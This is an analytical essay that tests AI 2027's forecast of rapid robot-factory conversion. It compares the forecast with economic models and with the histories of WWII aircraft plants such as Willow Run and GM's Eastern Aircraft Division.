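Forethought gives two reasons why that is too quick. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over ten years or so. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new set of factories. Second, building a factory in weeks would cost far more than building it in a year or two. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Taking out the wages of engineers and managers, whom AI would replace, brings it back to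 about a year.

Forethought arrives at a doubling time of about one year by two different methods, but their agreement is less convincing because the methods leave so much room for adjustment. Each begins with a simple ratio and then applies several corrections, most of them guessed factors of two or more. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note. The appendix that settles on about a year ends by saying that the first doublings are likely to take "a few years". If each doubling took three years instead of one, ten doublings would take thirty years instead of ten.

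A yearly doubling on its own is also much too slow for AI 2027. To reach a million robots a month, humanoid makers would have to multiply their present output by about 700, which takes nine or ten doublings. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings of output, as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three, in line with Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole, reaching a million a month would take a little over five years. In the most favourable case, where it doubled after every one, it would take about two years.

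So a forecast of a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence requires the large first batch that converted factories would supply. Forethought expects a transition period in which existing capital switches to making robots, and says this will speed things up, but it gives no figure for the period. Elsewhere it says that making millions of humanoids will take years after someone has developed a perfect one.

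### Binder's automated economy

AI 2027 compared a car factory with its own weight in cars, but left out the factory's suppliers. Binder includes them by using input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. Such tables show, for example, how much aluminium aircraft makers need and how much electricity aluminium smelters need. His tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

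An economy that makes its own workers can use all its output to expand, except what it uses up in production. To see how fast it could grow, suppose it has only one industry, with a factory worth $500,000 that produces $1 million of goods a year. The industry uses up half of these goods as materials and spare parts. The other half is enough to build a second factory, so the industry doubles every year.

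With many industries the idea is the same, but the economy has to make everything in the right proportions. In the standard notation, *x* is the list of what each industry produces, *A* is what the industries use up for each unit they produce, and *B* is the equipment and buildings they need for each unit. If nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

where *g* is the rate of growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that makes *g* as large as possible. Binder replaces human labour with robots and chips, applies the method to the 2017 tables, and finds that output could double about once a year.

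The result is fairly robust. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes it, because they are a small part of the total. The economy still doubles in well under two years when construction time is included. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Binder assumes only AI that can do human work and robots that it can control, not superintelligence or new technology.

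This is good evidence for AI 2027's claim that a robot economy, once running, could double in about a year. It is better evidence than the weight of a car factory because it covers mines, power stations and machine tools. It doesn't show that the economy could reach that point quickly.

Binder modelled that step separately, with 71 broad industries. Today's economy is poorly suited to rapid growth because it has many industries that serve consumers, few autonomous robots, and a shortage of the machine tools that would make more robots. In the model, investors would outbid everyone else for machines and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few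 years.

Changing over to the new products is the slow part in Binder's model and the fast part in AI 2027. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Binder's model doesn't include superintelligence. If his "few years" meant three, and superintelligence made everything three times faster, robot production would pass AI 2027's rate of 12 million a year after about one year. But that only applies Alexander's factor to a different baseline. Binder also gives a reason to think that an ordinary build-out would take years, even with unlimited money and AIs as capable as people. Machine tools are scarce and it takes machine tools to make more of them, a constraint that better management would do least to ease.

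The model may be too optimistic about particular parts because it has only 71 industries. Robot reducers would be part of a much larger total for machinery, so the model would probably not show a shortage of them if machinery overall were plentiful.

### AI 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the two countries also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all sides can monitor. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33.

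According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the agreement in the scenario limits the growth of robot production to a factor of four each year and sets an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The review doesn't make clear whether the cap covers a year's production or every robot in the country. If production has been quadrupling each year, though, about three-quarters of all robots are less than a year old. On either reading, American factories would then be making between 60 and 80 million robots in 2032, or five to seven for every car they make now.

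That is much more than a million a month, and it happens eight years before superintelligence. But it also happens about four years after AI 2027's date, and the extra time is the main reason it doesn't require anyone to convert a car plant in a few months. Humanoid makers now produce around 17,000 robots a year. If they quadrupled output every year for six years, they would be making about 70 million a year. To do that, they would have to grow faster than Tesla did in most of its good years, and keep it up until 2032.

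*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is by a reader who thinks the plan is excellent but wishes it had explained its robot forecasts in more detail. If humanoid makers' output grew fourfold each year, it would reach AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month in a little under five years, some time in 2031.

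## Willow Run, the bomber plant behind the three-year figure

During the Second World War, Ford made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber, at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. By the spring of 1944, about three years after Ford broke ground, the plant was finishing roughly one bomber per working hour. Alexander's three-year figure is therefore about right for Willow Run, but Ford spent that time setting up a new plant on farmland with government money, not converting a car factory.

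### From the contract to a bomber an hour

The government had originally hoped to use existing car plants. At a meeting in October 1940, the defence official William Knudsen asked the car makers for parts for 12,000 bombers, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the service's official history, The Army Air Forces in World War II. They were to use the factories and tools they already had, and nobody discussed new plants.

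That December the Army decided that the B-24 was the bomber it most wanted. Its designer, Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego, had completed only seven, according to Quigley's history of the plant. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, proposed a mile-long factory that would make one B-24 an hour. The government at first turned him down, but on 3 March 1941, according to Business Insider, Ford won a contract for 800 complete bombers and 1,200 "knock-down" kits, sets of parts for other companies to assemble.

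Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. When President Roosevelt approved a larger bomber programme that May, the government enlarged the plans for Willow Run by about 200%, to make 200 complete aircraft and 150 kits a month. Workers began making parts in September 1941, and builders poured the last concrete for the airfield three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

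Sources date the first complete bomber differently. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* says it left the line within 14 months of ground-breaking, which would be June 1942. The official history counts deliveries from September. Very few more followed that year. The monthly figures to April 1943 below come from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a captioned set of photographs from The Henry Ford, the museum that holds Ford's archive. The April 1944 figure comes from the current version, The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and the last figure is the official peak for complete aircraft.

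| Period | Bombers |
|---|---|
| 1942, whole year | 56 |
| January 1943 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| April 1944 | 453 |
| August 1944 | 428 |

The official peak is lower than the output four months earlier, probably because the museum counts kits as bombers. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* reports that another 2,685 followed the 6,000th, for a total of 8,685. That total includes 1,893 kits, each with about 80% of a bomber's parts, which workers in Texas and Oklahoma still had to assemble. If the April figure also includes kits, the famous rate of a bomber an hour counted some kits as finished bombers. Counting only complete aircraft, Ford came close to that rate in August 1944, with one about every 66 minutes if the plant worked the same hours as in April.

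The rate of one bomber an hour also counts only working hours. In April 1944 the plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, or 468 hours in total, so it never came near the 720 bombers a month that one an hour around the clock would give. A million robots a month would be about 2,200 times its output that April.

Other figures for the plant are less reliable. According to a caption to The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941*, it was making 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944. Elsewhere the museum describes 650 only as Ford's plan, which lapsed when the government cut its orders. Time reported that Charles E. Wilson of the War Production Board visited and promised 500 a month by the next snowfall, which came the following day.

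Alexander's figure of three years fits this chronology reasonably well. April 1944 came 36 months after ground-breaking and 37 months after the contract. Alexander counts from the decision to begin, which gives 40 months if that decision came in December 1940. But the output of 453 was well above the 350 aircraft and kits that the government planned for in 1941, so Ford must have reached the planned rate somewhat before April. These differences are too small to matter much to a forecast, and the kind of project that took three years matters more.

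### Why Ford built a new plant

Willow Run was almost certainly a new plant. *You didn't build that* (Rauchway, 2023) reproduces its entry in the Civilian Production Administration's list of war factories, which classes it as a "New Plant" costing $94.9 million, all public money. The Army Air Forces' historians also call it a "gigantic new plant".

The car makers had two reasons for not using their existing factories. First, the Air Corps thought that car plants lacked the floor space and clearance for assembling large aircraft without extensive alterations. Second, car makers were enjoying their best sales since 1929, and no company would give up its place in the market by converting unless its competitors did the same. In January 1941 officials decided not to restrict car production for the next six months, and the larger companies then persuaded the government to authorise new plants.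 The government didn't halt passenger car production until after January 1942, nine months after Ford broke ground at Willow Run.

So Alexander is wrong to use Willow Run as his example of a car factory that became a bomber factory. Later in the interview with Patel, he partly describes the real history, recalling that the "bomber retooling" involved a giant factory in the middle of nowhere, with workers' housing going up at the same time. Because Willow Run was newly built, it is a fair precedent for the new factories in AI 2027's race ending but a poor one for the converted car plants in its slowdown ending.

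The mistake doesn't necessarily make the forecast too optimistic. Ford's two reasons for building a new plant wouldn't apply to robots, since a humanoid fits easily inside a car plant and OpenBrain would own the plants it wanted to convert. An existing building would have saved Ford some time, but probably less than the five months between ground-breaking and the first parts, because Ford was designing its tools during construction and clearing out the old machines would have taken time. Even if it had saved the full five months, Willow Run would have taken over two and a half years.

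Ford did carry over its staff and methods from cars. It set up a full assembly line from the start, for an aircraft that Consolidated had been building in small numbers. Even so, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had asked for.

### Which delays were mistakes

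Much at Willow Run supported Alexander's phrase "comedy of errors". By 1943 people were calling the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943, and was unimpressed by Ford's explanations. That September the Army's Materiel Command seriously suggested that the government take over the management. But not all of the delays were due to Ford's mistakes.

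Aircraft makers shaped aluminium with soft-metal dies, which they thought were gentler on the parts. Ford insisted on the hard steel dies it used for cars, a controversial choice. According to The Henry Ford museum, the steel dies proved safe, more precise and longer lasting. But they required an enormous amount of work in advance, because the plant needed more than 30,000 of them, as many as eight or nine changes of car model would take. Steel is also harder to rework, which probably made it more expensive to alter the aircraft later.

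The Army kept changing the bomber's design. It issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before Ford had completed a bomber, and later changes sometimes stopped production. Each change meant reworking part of an assembly line that depended on a fixed design.

Better planning might have grouped these changes into fewer batches, but it couldn't have removed the need for them. Crews learned in combat that they needed more armour, guns or fuel, and their needs differed between the Arctic and the desert. The Army let factories make a standard model and send finished aircraft to separate modification centres, the first of which opened in January 1942. This kept the production figures up, but some of the aircraft counted in them weren't yet usable. More than 900 new B-24s were still waiting for modification in January 1945, according to General Aviation News' *Production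 miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020).

Ford caused some of its own difficulties. Its engineers set hole tolerances as they would have for a car, and Consolidated's engineers had to correct them. Dutch Kindelberger, the president of the rival North American Aviation, had predicted this kind of trouble: "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight" (quoted in Assembly Magazine's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*).

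The lack of housing was a planning failure too, though Ford shared the blame. The plant eventually employed about 42,500 people on a rural site, but Ford, the federal government and several local officials had all assumed that workers would commute. The government built a highway to the plant in 1942. According to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*, it didn't build a community for the workers until 1943, when the plant had been making parts for more than a year. So the housing went up after the factory, not alongside it as Alexander remembers.

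Houses alone wouldn't have solved the labour problem. The draft was taking young men, and aircraft makers in general had to hire 2,100 people in 1942 for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. Recruits at Willow Run also needed training, since few had ever worked on an aircraft and each bomber had more than 300,000 rivets.

Ford was also trying to copy an aircraft designed some 2,000 miles away by Consolidated, which wasn't an easy company to learn from. Rauchway quotes an official who wrote in 1941 that he had never seen so large a firm run so "haphazardly", and the administration helped to push out Consolidated's chief executive. Ford had to make new blueprints before it could make the aircraft. A better-run Consolidated would have helped, but it too would have had little experience of making B-24s to pass on.

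There were also shortages that affected everyone. Machine tools were scarce from 1940 to 1942, and Ford fell behind on aircraft engines in the spring of 1941 because it lacked them. Aluminium was short until the summer of 1943. Bad management was part of the trouble here too. Some companies hoarded aluminium that others badly needed, and supplies flowed more smoothly once the government adopted a better allocation system in 1943.

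| Cause of delay | When | Could better planning have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car-style hole tolerances | Early production | Yes |
| No housing near the plant | 1941 to 1943 | Yes |
| Steel dies | Tooling from 1941 | Not clearly a mistake, but made changes costlier |
| Design changes | From late 1940 | Only in part, since many came from combat |
| Enlargement of the plant | Spring 1941 | No, it followed from a larger order |
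| Recruiting and training | Throughout | In part, through housing |
| Learning from Consolidated | From early 1941 | In part, since the B-24 was itself new |
| Machine tools | 1940 to 1942 | Mostly not |
| Aluminium | Until summer 1943 | In part, through fairer allocation |

Most of these causes are mixtures, and because they overlapped it is hard to say how many months of delay any of them caused. People at the time disagreed too. In March 1943 Wilson told the President that aircraft production was behind mainly because of poor management, and the Army Air Forces replied that the cause was a shortage of materials. Both had an interest in the answer, since Wilson's colleagues were responsible for supplying the materials and the Army tended to take the manufacturers' side.

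The official historians, who had less at stake, conclude that many of the causes of Ford's difficulties were beyond its control. They think the strongest criticism of Ford is how long it took to reach mass production. Both judgements seem fair. Willow Run is evidence that a better manager could have gone faster, but it is much weaker evidence that avoiding mistakes could have saved two of the three years.

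### Learning after the first bomber

More than half of the three years came after Ford completed its first aircraft. Ford needed 14 to 17 months from ground-breaking to build its first bomber, depending on which date is right, and another 19 to 22 months to reach a rate of one an hour. Fewer than a fifth of the 6,791 complete B-24s that Ford delivered were ready by the end of 1943.

During a ramp-up like this, factories learn to make the product with less labour, and the best evidence comes from plants other than Willow Run. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, a B-24 took 24,800 hours of labour in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later, a fall of 42%. Over the same year, Boeing's hours for a B-17 bomber fell by 47%, and the hours for a C-54 transport at Douglas's Santa Monica plant fell by 56%. Consolidated had been delivering production B-24s since the middle of 1941, so its savings came from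 repeatedly building the aircraft rather than from constructing or converting a factory.

*The Production Record* doesn't include Willow Run in its table of labour hours, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for April 1944. If all 42,500 workers had been at the plant that month, each working one nine-hour shift a day, they would have put in about 22,000 hours per bomber or kit. The true figure was probably lower, because 42,500 was the peak workforce. At 22,000 hours each, the 37 bombers of January 1943 would have needed only about 3,500 people. Ford surely had many more than that on the payroll by then, so its hours per bomber must have fallen substantially by April 1944.

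Even if superintelligences could design the tools and refit a car plant instantly, increasing production at the pace Ford managed at Willow Run would still take them more than a year and a half.

They might well shorten the ramp, because only part of the learning was workers getting used to their jobs. Ford's engineers also replaced some riveted assemblies with castings, which were quicker to make, and reduced the landing gear pivot to three large castings. A superintelligence might think of such improvements before production began. It would find it harder to predict which of a million parts would fit badly, or which supplier would deliver late.

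### One plant among many

Willow Run wasn't especially fast, even for a newly built plant. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, new aircraft assembly plants took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to produce their first acceptable aircraft, and 31 months to reach full operation. Willow Run produced its first bomber slightly sooner than average, but took longer than average to get from there to full operation.

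The comparison is a little unfair to Ford. Bomber plants generally took longer than fighter plants, and Willow Run was meant to produce far more than most. In 1944 it produced a greater weight of airframes than any other plant in the country, and about half as much as all of Germany. Even so, the average helps show how much the "comedy of errors" delayed the plant. If Ford had avoided every mistake that made it slower than a typical manufacturer, it would have saved about five months. To finish in one year, it would have had to save another nineteen months by avoiding delays that other companies also suffered.

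Some of those companies presumably made avoidable mistakes too, so 31 months isn't a minimum, and Willow Run doesn't provide one either. An experienced manufacturer, with public money and a war to win, took about three years there to mass-produce a complicated machine it had never made before. Because the factory was new, we can't infer how quickly a manufacturer could have done the same in an existing one. The official historians found that converting a plant usually took less time than building one, so a real conversion might give AI 2027 a shorter baseline than the one Alexander used.

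## Car plants that were converted in 1942

General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division is a much closer precedent for AI 2027's converted factories than Willow Run. In 1942, its five East Coast plants switched from making cars, car bodies, door hardware and batteries to making fighters and torpedo bombers for the Navy. The first fighter flew seven months after the company set up the division, but the plants took more than two years to reach the output the Navy wanted.

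### Emptying the plants

Late in 1941 the government restricted the materials that went into cars, and parts of the industry began to run out of work. The GM plant at Trenton, New Jersey, which made hinges, locks and window regulators, stopped on 12 December, five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, the Navy wanted Grumman, an aircraft maker on Long Island, to develop a new fighter, the Hellcat, but still needed large numbers of the company's older Wildcat fighter and its Avenger torpedo bomber. Grumman lacked the facilities to do all this, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, so the Navy turned to GM's idle plants.

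GM's managers had expected to make components and were surprised to learn that Grumman wanted whole aircraft, and then that it wanted two different models. GM formed the new division on 21 January 1942. The Navy sent letters of intent in early February and signed contracts in late March, though History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat* dates the Wildcat contract to 18 April. Work had begun well before the contracts, so January is the fairest date to measure the conversion from.

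| Plant | Product before the war | Job for Eastern | First output in 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden, New Jersey | Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Pontiacs | Most of the Wildcat, and its final assembly | Complete fighter, 31 August |
| Trenton, New Jersey | Door and window hardware | Avenger centre fuselage and final assembly | Complete bomber, 11 November |
| Baltimore, Maryland | Chevrolet bodies | Avenger rear fuselage and tail | Rear fuselage, 29 July |
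| Tarrytown, New York | Chevrolet bodies | Avenger wings | Set of wings, 1 October |
| Bloomfield, New Jersey | Car batteries | Wiring, tubing and hydraulics for both aircraft | Set of fighter parts, 4 July |

Tarrytown and Baltimore began removing their car equipment almost immediately. Workers tagged each machine, greased it against rust and put it into storage. Trenton needed a new 182,000-square-foot warehouse for the equipment it removed. At Linden, according to General Aviation News, builders raised the roof by 26 feet so that overhead cranes could move fighters. Linden and Trenton also each needed an airfield. Bloomfield kept making batteries until May while workers set up new departments around the old ones.

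### What Grumman provided

GM sent supervisors, engineers and foremen to Grumman, where they worked on the assembly line for weeks. They found that Grumman relied on skilled workers to interpret fairly loose drawings. GM was used to having an exact drawing for every part, because most of its workers did one narrow job and could not be expected to work out missing details. The Wildcat had 10,963 parts, and the Navy insisted that Eastern's be interchangeable with Grumman's, so Eastern's engineers had to make their own full-size drawings, often by measuring the parts.

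Grumman supplied a complete example of each aircraft, and ten more with removable screws instead of rivets, so that Eastern's staff could take them apart and reassemble them. It also supplied parts for the first aircraft that Eastern assembled. Even so, reliable information remained scarce for more than a year. At one point the Tarrytown plant was using six different sets of specifications.

Eastern had agreed not to use Grumman's suppliers or recruit from other aircraft companies, the two things that would have helped it most. So it had to find its own suppliers and train its own workers, many of whom had never worked in a factory. Between January and October 1942, nearly 2,600 people completed courses at Trenton alone. By the end of the year the division employed 22,848 people, twice the peacetime peak of the five plants.

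Workers at Linden built the first Wildcat by hand, before some of the plant's departments existed. The first Avenger nearly crashed. Its pilot switched to a reserve fuel tank in flight and got no fuel, because someone had installed a valve backwards, and he had to glide in to land. In a car, an inspector or a mechanic would have caught the same mistake at little expense. The stricter standard for aircraft was one of the harder things for car workers to learn, and a robot that works near people would probably need one closer to it than to the standard for cars.

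### From the first aircraft to volume output

By the end of 1942 Eastern had delivered three Avengers and 23 Wildcats, 14 more Wildcats than the Navy had scheduled. Avenger output reached 75 a month in June 1943, 100 in July and 215 in November. Linden's output was 15 times as high in December 1943 as in January. Linden reached its peak in April 1944, 27 months after GM formed the division, and that spring Trenton reached the peak then planned for it. The Navy later asked for more Avengers, and Eastern's monthly output of them peaked at 400 in March 1945.

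The Navy kept raising its targets, so Eastern would probably have needed less than 27 months for the original order. In December 1942, when Trenton had delivered at most one aircraft, the Navy raised the bomber schedule by half. If 100 Avengers a month counts as volume output, the figure is 18 months instead. But AI 2027 also assumes a very high rate of output, so 27 months seems the better comparison.

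Much of this time went into replacing improvised methods. The early aircraft needed selective assembly, in which workers try one part after another until one fits. Eastern gradually split large jobs into smaller ones, each with its own fixture. At Linden, this cut the work on one stage of the fuselage from 150 hours to 75. A better fixture for the tail fin cut one job from nearly two hours to 20 minutes.

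The aircraft designs changed at the same time. By the end of 1943 Trenton had handled more than 500 design changes to the Avenger. Linden had to introduce an improved Wildcat while still building the old one. This change was about as large as a new car model, for which a car plant would have shut down. Both plants missed their schedules that October. In February 1944 a labour dispute at a supplier with 120 employees nearly halted the whole Wildcat line for lack of one small part.

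### How long the building work took

Clearing and refitting a building took little of the 27 months, as two smaller conversions show. Eastern needed more space at Baltimore and Tarrytown, and the Chevrolet plants next door were finishing their Army truck work. At Baltimore, workers began removing machinery from 74,000 square feet of the Chevrolet plant on 5 February 1943, and the space was ready eight weeks later, on 1 April. At Tarrytown, they began dismantling on 23 December 1942. They reinforced the floor, rewired the production area and moved in 83 tons of equipment in one week. The first new conveyor was running on 8 April, after 15 weeks.

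By then, Eastern already knew how to make the parts. It had drawings, tools, suppliers and trained workers in the building next door and was only adding space. Under those conditions, people in 1943 converted car plants in two to four months without AI. AI 2027's four or five months is therefore not an absurd estimate for the building work. The difficulty is that robot makers would need everything else ready on the day the last car left the line.

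### Other companies, and the months compared

Packard, a luxury carmaker and another well-known example of conversion, built a new factory for aircraft engines rather than simply switching over a car plant. In September 1940 it agreed to build the Merlin, a British engine designed by Rolls-Royce. In a radio address that December, Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, mentioned that the company had just finished pouring the concrete for the factory. Packard ran its first Merlins in August 1941 and produced them in quantity during 1942. Chrysler's tank arsenal near Detroit was also newly built. Like Ford, Packard and Chrysler started this work while they were still selling cars.

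The table includes the new aircraft plants from the previous section for comparison.

| Project | Kind of plant | Counted from | Months to first unit | Months to volume output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcat at Linden | Converted | January 1942 | 7 | 27 |
| Avenger at Trenton | Converted | January 1942 | 10 | About 27 (18 to reach 100 a month) |
| Merlin at Packard | Partly new | September 1940 | 11 | 16 to 27 (during 1942) |
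| B-24 at Willow Run | New | April 1941 | 14 to 17 | 36 |
| Average aircraft assembly plant | New | Start of construction | 18 | 31 |

An existing building helped Eastern produce its first aircraft eight to eleven months sooner than the average new plant, but it reached volume output only about four months sooner. The comparison is rough because Eastern's single-engine aircraft were easier to build than a heavy bomber, and its first ones contained Grumman's parts. Still, judging by the first aircraft alone would make conversion seem far quicker than it was.

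The last column is the relevant one for the scenario, which forecasts a monthly rate. Dividing Eastern's 27 months by AI 2027's speed-up factor of five gives 5.4 months. That is close to the four or five months in the slowdown ending, and to the roughly six months between the creation of the zones and the end of 2028 in the race ending. Alexander's factor of three would give nine months. The factor of five did not fit the slowdown ending when applied to Willow Run, but it fits both endings fairly well when applied to Eastern, which was a real conversion. AI 2027 doesn't mention Eastern, so the fit may be luck.

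Eastern was copying aircraft that Grumman was already building, and its staff could visit Grumman's plant to see how they were made. The factories in AI 2027 would lack this advantage because their robots are new designs, and the 27 months include no time for developing them.

Eastern's record is stronger evidence against the assumption that a plant can make one robot for each car it gives up. Linden had once assembled 18,832 cars in a month, but it made fewer than 6,000 Wildcats in the whole war. Todd and Shulman count by weight instead. A Wildcat weighed no more than about two cars, so by weight Linden should have made over 9,000 a month, or around 4,700 after Todd's allowance for lost efficiency. Both rules predict far more Wildcats than Linden made. The drop in output would presumably be much smaller for humanoids, which are much simpler than fighters.

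Labour was part of the reason. The Tarrytown plant normally employed about 1,300 people and made up to 576 car bodies a day. By early 1944 it had more than 9,000 employees, making wings and other sections for a bomber of which 215 were built in November 1943.

### Reuther's plan for 500 planes a day

A year before Pearl Harbor, Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed using car plants to build 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation. Philip Murray, the head of the union's parent organisation, sent the plan to President Roosevelt in December 1940. Papers Past's *SERIOUS STUDY*, a newspaper report from that month, gives the planned output as about 150,000 a year and says Roosevelt told reporters that officials were seriously studying the idea.

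The text, in Wayne State University's *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940), argues roughly as follows:

1. Car makers could produce eight million cars a year but were making about half that. Dodge could have made its whole year's output in 111 working days, and Nash in about 50.
2. Much of the capacity was idle because the industry worked flat out for a few months and then slowed down. If it spread production over the year, it could free machinery without making fewer cars.
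3. New aircraft factories would need machines that largely duplicated the idle ones. It would be quicker to make only the dies, jigs and fixtures that adapted the old machines to aircraft parts.
4. This would take six months, while a new factory would take at least 18.

Reuther's best evidence was that GM's Cadillac plant in Detroit was already making some of the most difficult parts of the Allison aircraft engine on retooled Cadillac machinery. He also proposed delaying new car models so that the industry's tool and die makers could work on aircraft.

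Defence production experts soon called Reuther's plan impractical because machine tools and aluminium were scarce and the car plants already had other defence work, according to the Auckland Star's *PLAN TOO AMBITIOUS?* (1941). In January 1941, Reuther's union collected more objections from the press in a list that survives with his speeches. Critics said that a car engine gave about 100 horsepower, while a combat aircraft needed well over 1,000. Car makers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft engine parts needed 40,000 pounds. Critics also said that building 500 aircraft a day would take a million workers, and that idle machine tools would not help with most of the job, because machining was only a small part of the labour in an aircraft, while riveting took 20 to 25%.

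William Knudsen, the defence official who had asked the car makers for bomber parts that October, had run General Motors. Time reported that he wanted the companies' knowledge of mass production and did not expect them to convert their specialised machines and assembly lines to making aircraft.

The argument continued in March 1942, when Reuther debated C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors (not the War Production Board official of the same name). In the transcript, Wayne State University's *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson says Reuther had overstated the spare capacity and that very few of GM's heavy presses could make wings or fuselages. Reuther's plan had assumed a single model of fighter without specifying its engine, while the armed forces needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft. Wilson also called it a "guns and butter" plan, because car production would have continued.

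Events in 1942 did not really test Reuther's plan. He had proposed fitting aircraft work in among the cars, whereas Eastern had whole plants to itself because car production had stopped. His plan would have been harder to organise, though it would have started a year earlier.

### How many machines the car plants reused

Reuther and Wilson disagreed about machine tools partly because they were thinking of different parts of the aircraft. Reuther talked most about engines. Car and aircraft engines both have crankshafts, pistons and valves, which manufacturers cut on the same basic kinds of lathe, grinder and milling machine. Wilson's example of the presses concerned the airframe, where the two industries had much less in common.

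Geschelin's wartime engineering paper, *CONVERSION for WAR*, describes car plants converting with virtually no new machine tools, which supports Reuther. But it also reports that a connecting rod took 93 machining operations for the Allison engine and 25 for a Cadillac car engine, while a crankshaft took 80 and 62. If every operation took the same time, machines that had made 100 Cadillac rods would make only 27 for the Allison, so a company could reuse every machine it owned and still lose most of its capacity for making a particular part.

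Eastern, which made airframes, could reuse some of its old equipment. The Tarrytown plant eventually reused 40% of its equipment, but it also ordered 375 new machines and 2,155 new tools in the spring of 1942, and searched the country until December for a large hydraulic press. At the Bloomfield plant, few of the tools for making batteries were useful. Navy and manpower officials who inspected Eastern in early 1944 concluded that only a small proportion of its equipment had been completely suited to the work.

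Some of the old machines were better than what aircraft makers had. Trenton had used bending machines to shape car trim. Its engineers found that the same machines could bend more than 225 parts of the Avenger, doing in a few minutes work that took other aircraft plants between 1 and 50 hours by hand.

Late in the war, Wilson estimated in Time's *AUTOS* that by the following January GM would have only 17% of the machine tools it needed to make cars at half the prewar rate. If most of the missing tools were in use for war work, Reuther was more right than the car makers had admitted. But the figure would be just as low if GM had sold or scattered them, and Wilson was trying to persuade reporters that returning to car production would be slow.

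The buildings were easier to reuse than the machines, but they were too small. Critics had doubted that car plants had enough room for aircraft, and they were largely right. Bloomfield nearly doubled the size of its main plant and then took over another building from a bakery. Trenton had to bend its assembly line into an S to make it fit, and later extended the plant.

### Was Reuther right?

Reuther's estimate of six months was too optimistic. The Linden plant took seven months to produce one hand-built fighter, even though it was no longer making cars and had Grumman's help. His rate of 500 aircraft a day was further off. Eastern built about 13,400 aircraft in the whole war, which would have taken 27 days at that rate. Reuther proposed using all the car makers' spare capacity and Eastern had only five plants, but the gap is still very large.

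He was right, though, that converted plants would start producing sooner than new ones. In his radio address he predicted that the new plants would not start producing engines until the autumn of 1942. Willow Run's official deliveries of bombers began in September 1942. If GM had started converting Linden in January 1941 and worked as fast as it later did, its first Wildcat would have flown in August 1941.

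As with Willow Run, the obstacle was that the companies were still making cars. As late as 13 February 1942, officials at a conference were explaining to trade-paper editors why industry had to convert (War Production Board, *Converting Industry*, 1942).

The Army had tried to prepare for conversion before the war, with little success. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Army's purchasing offices surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half of them for particular weapons. But the surveys were based on such small requirements that they were mostly useless by July 1940. "Educational orders" were more promising. These were contracts for small batches that let a company learn to make an unfamiliar product and find out what tools it needed. The War Department had asked for them since 1927, but Congress did not provide substantial money until 1939. Aircraft makers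 feared competition from car companies and opposed giving them any of these orders. The Air Corps eventually received $14.5 million for educational orders, including $11 million in 1941 to prepare Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to make heavy bombers.

An educational order is cheap compared with a conversion, and it covers the work that took Eastern longest. A car maker that had built a few hundred humanoids before superintelligence arrived would already have drawings, suppliers and some trained staff. The speed of conversion in 2028 may therefore depend quite heavily on what car makers do with robots before then.

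### Falling productivity and improving plants

Economists disagree about whether wartime production made American industry more efficient. Alexander Field, an economic historian, argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that it made industry less efficient. He uses total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He calculates its growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that extra workers, hours, buildings and machines can account for. For manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, the result is negative. American factories made far more during the war because they used far more labour and capital, but they produced less from each unit of input than before.

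Field's explanation closely matches Eastern's first two years. Companies had to switch from products they knew well to ones they did not, with new workers and frequent shortages, and later had to switch back. They also hoarded scarce materials, which left other companies idle. The car makers had a lot to lose by switching. Between 1904 and 1940, the labour needed to build a car fell from 1,055 hours to 189, according to a table in Reuther's papers that the union calculated from census data. Much of what the industry learned in those years was about cars and was no use for building a torpedo bomber.

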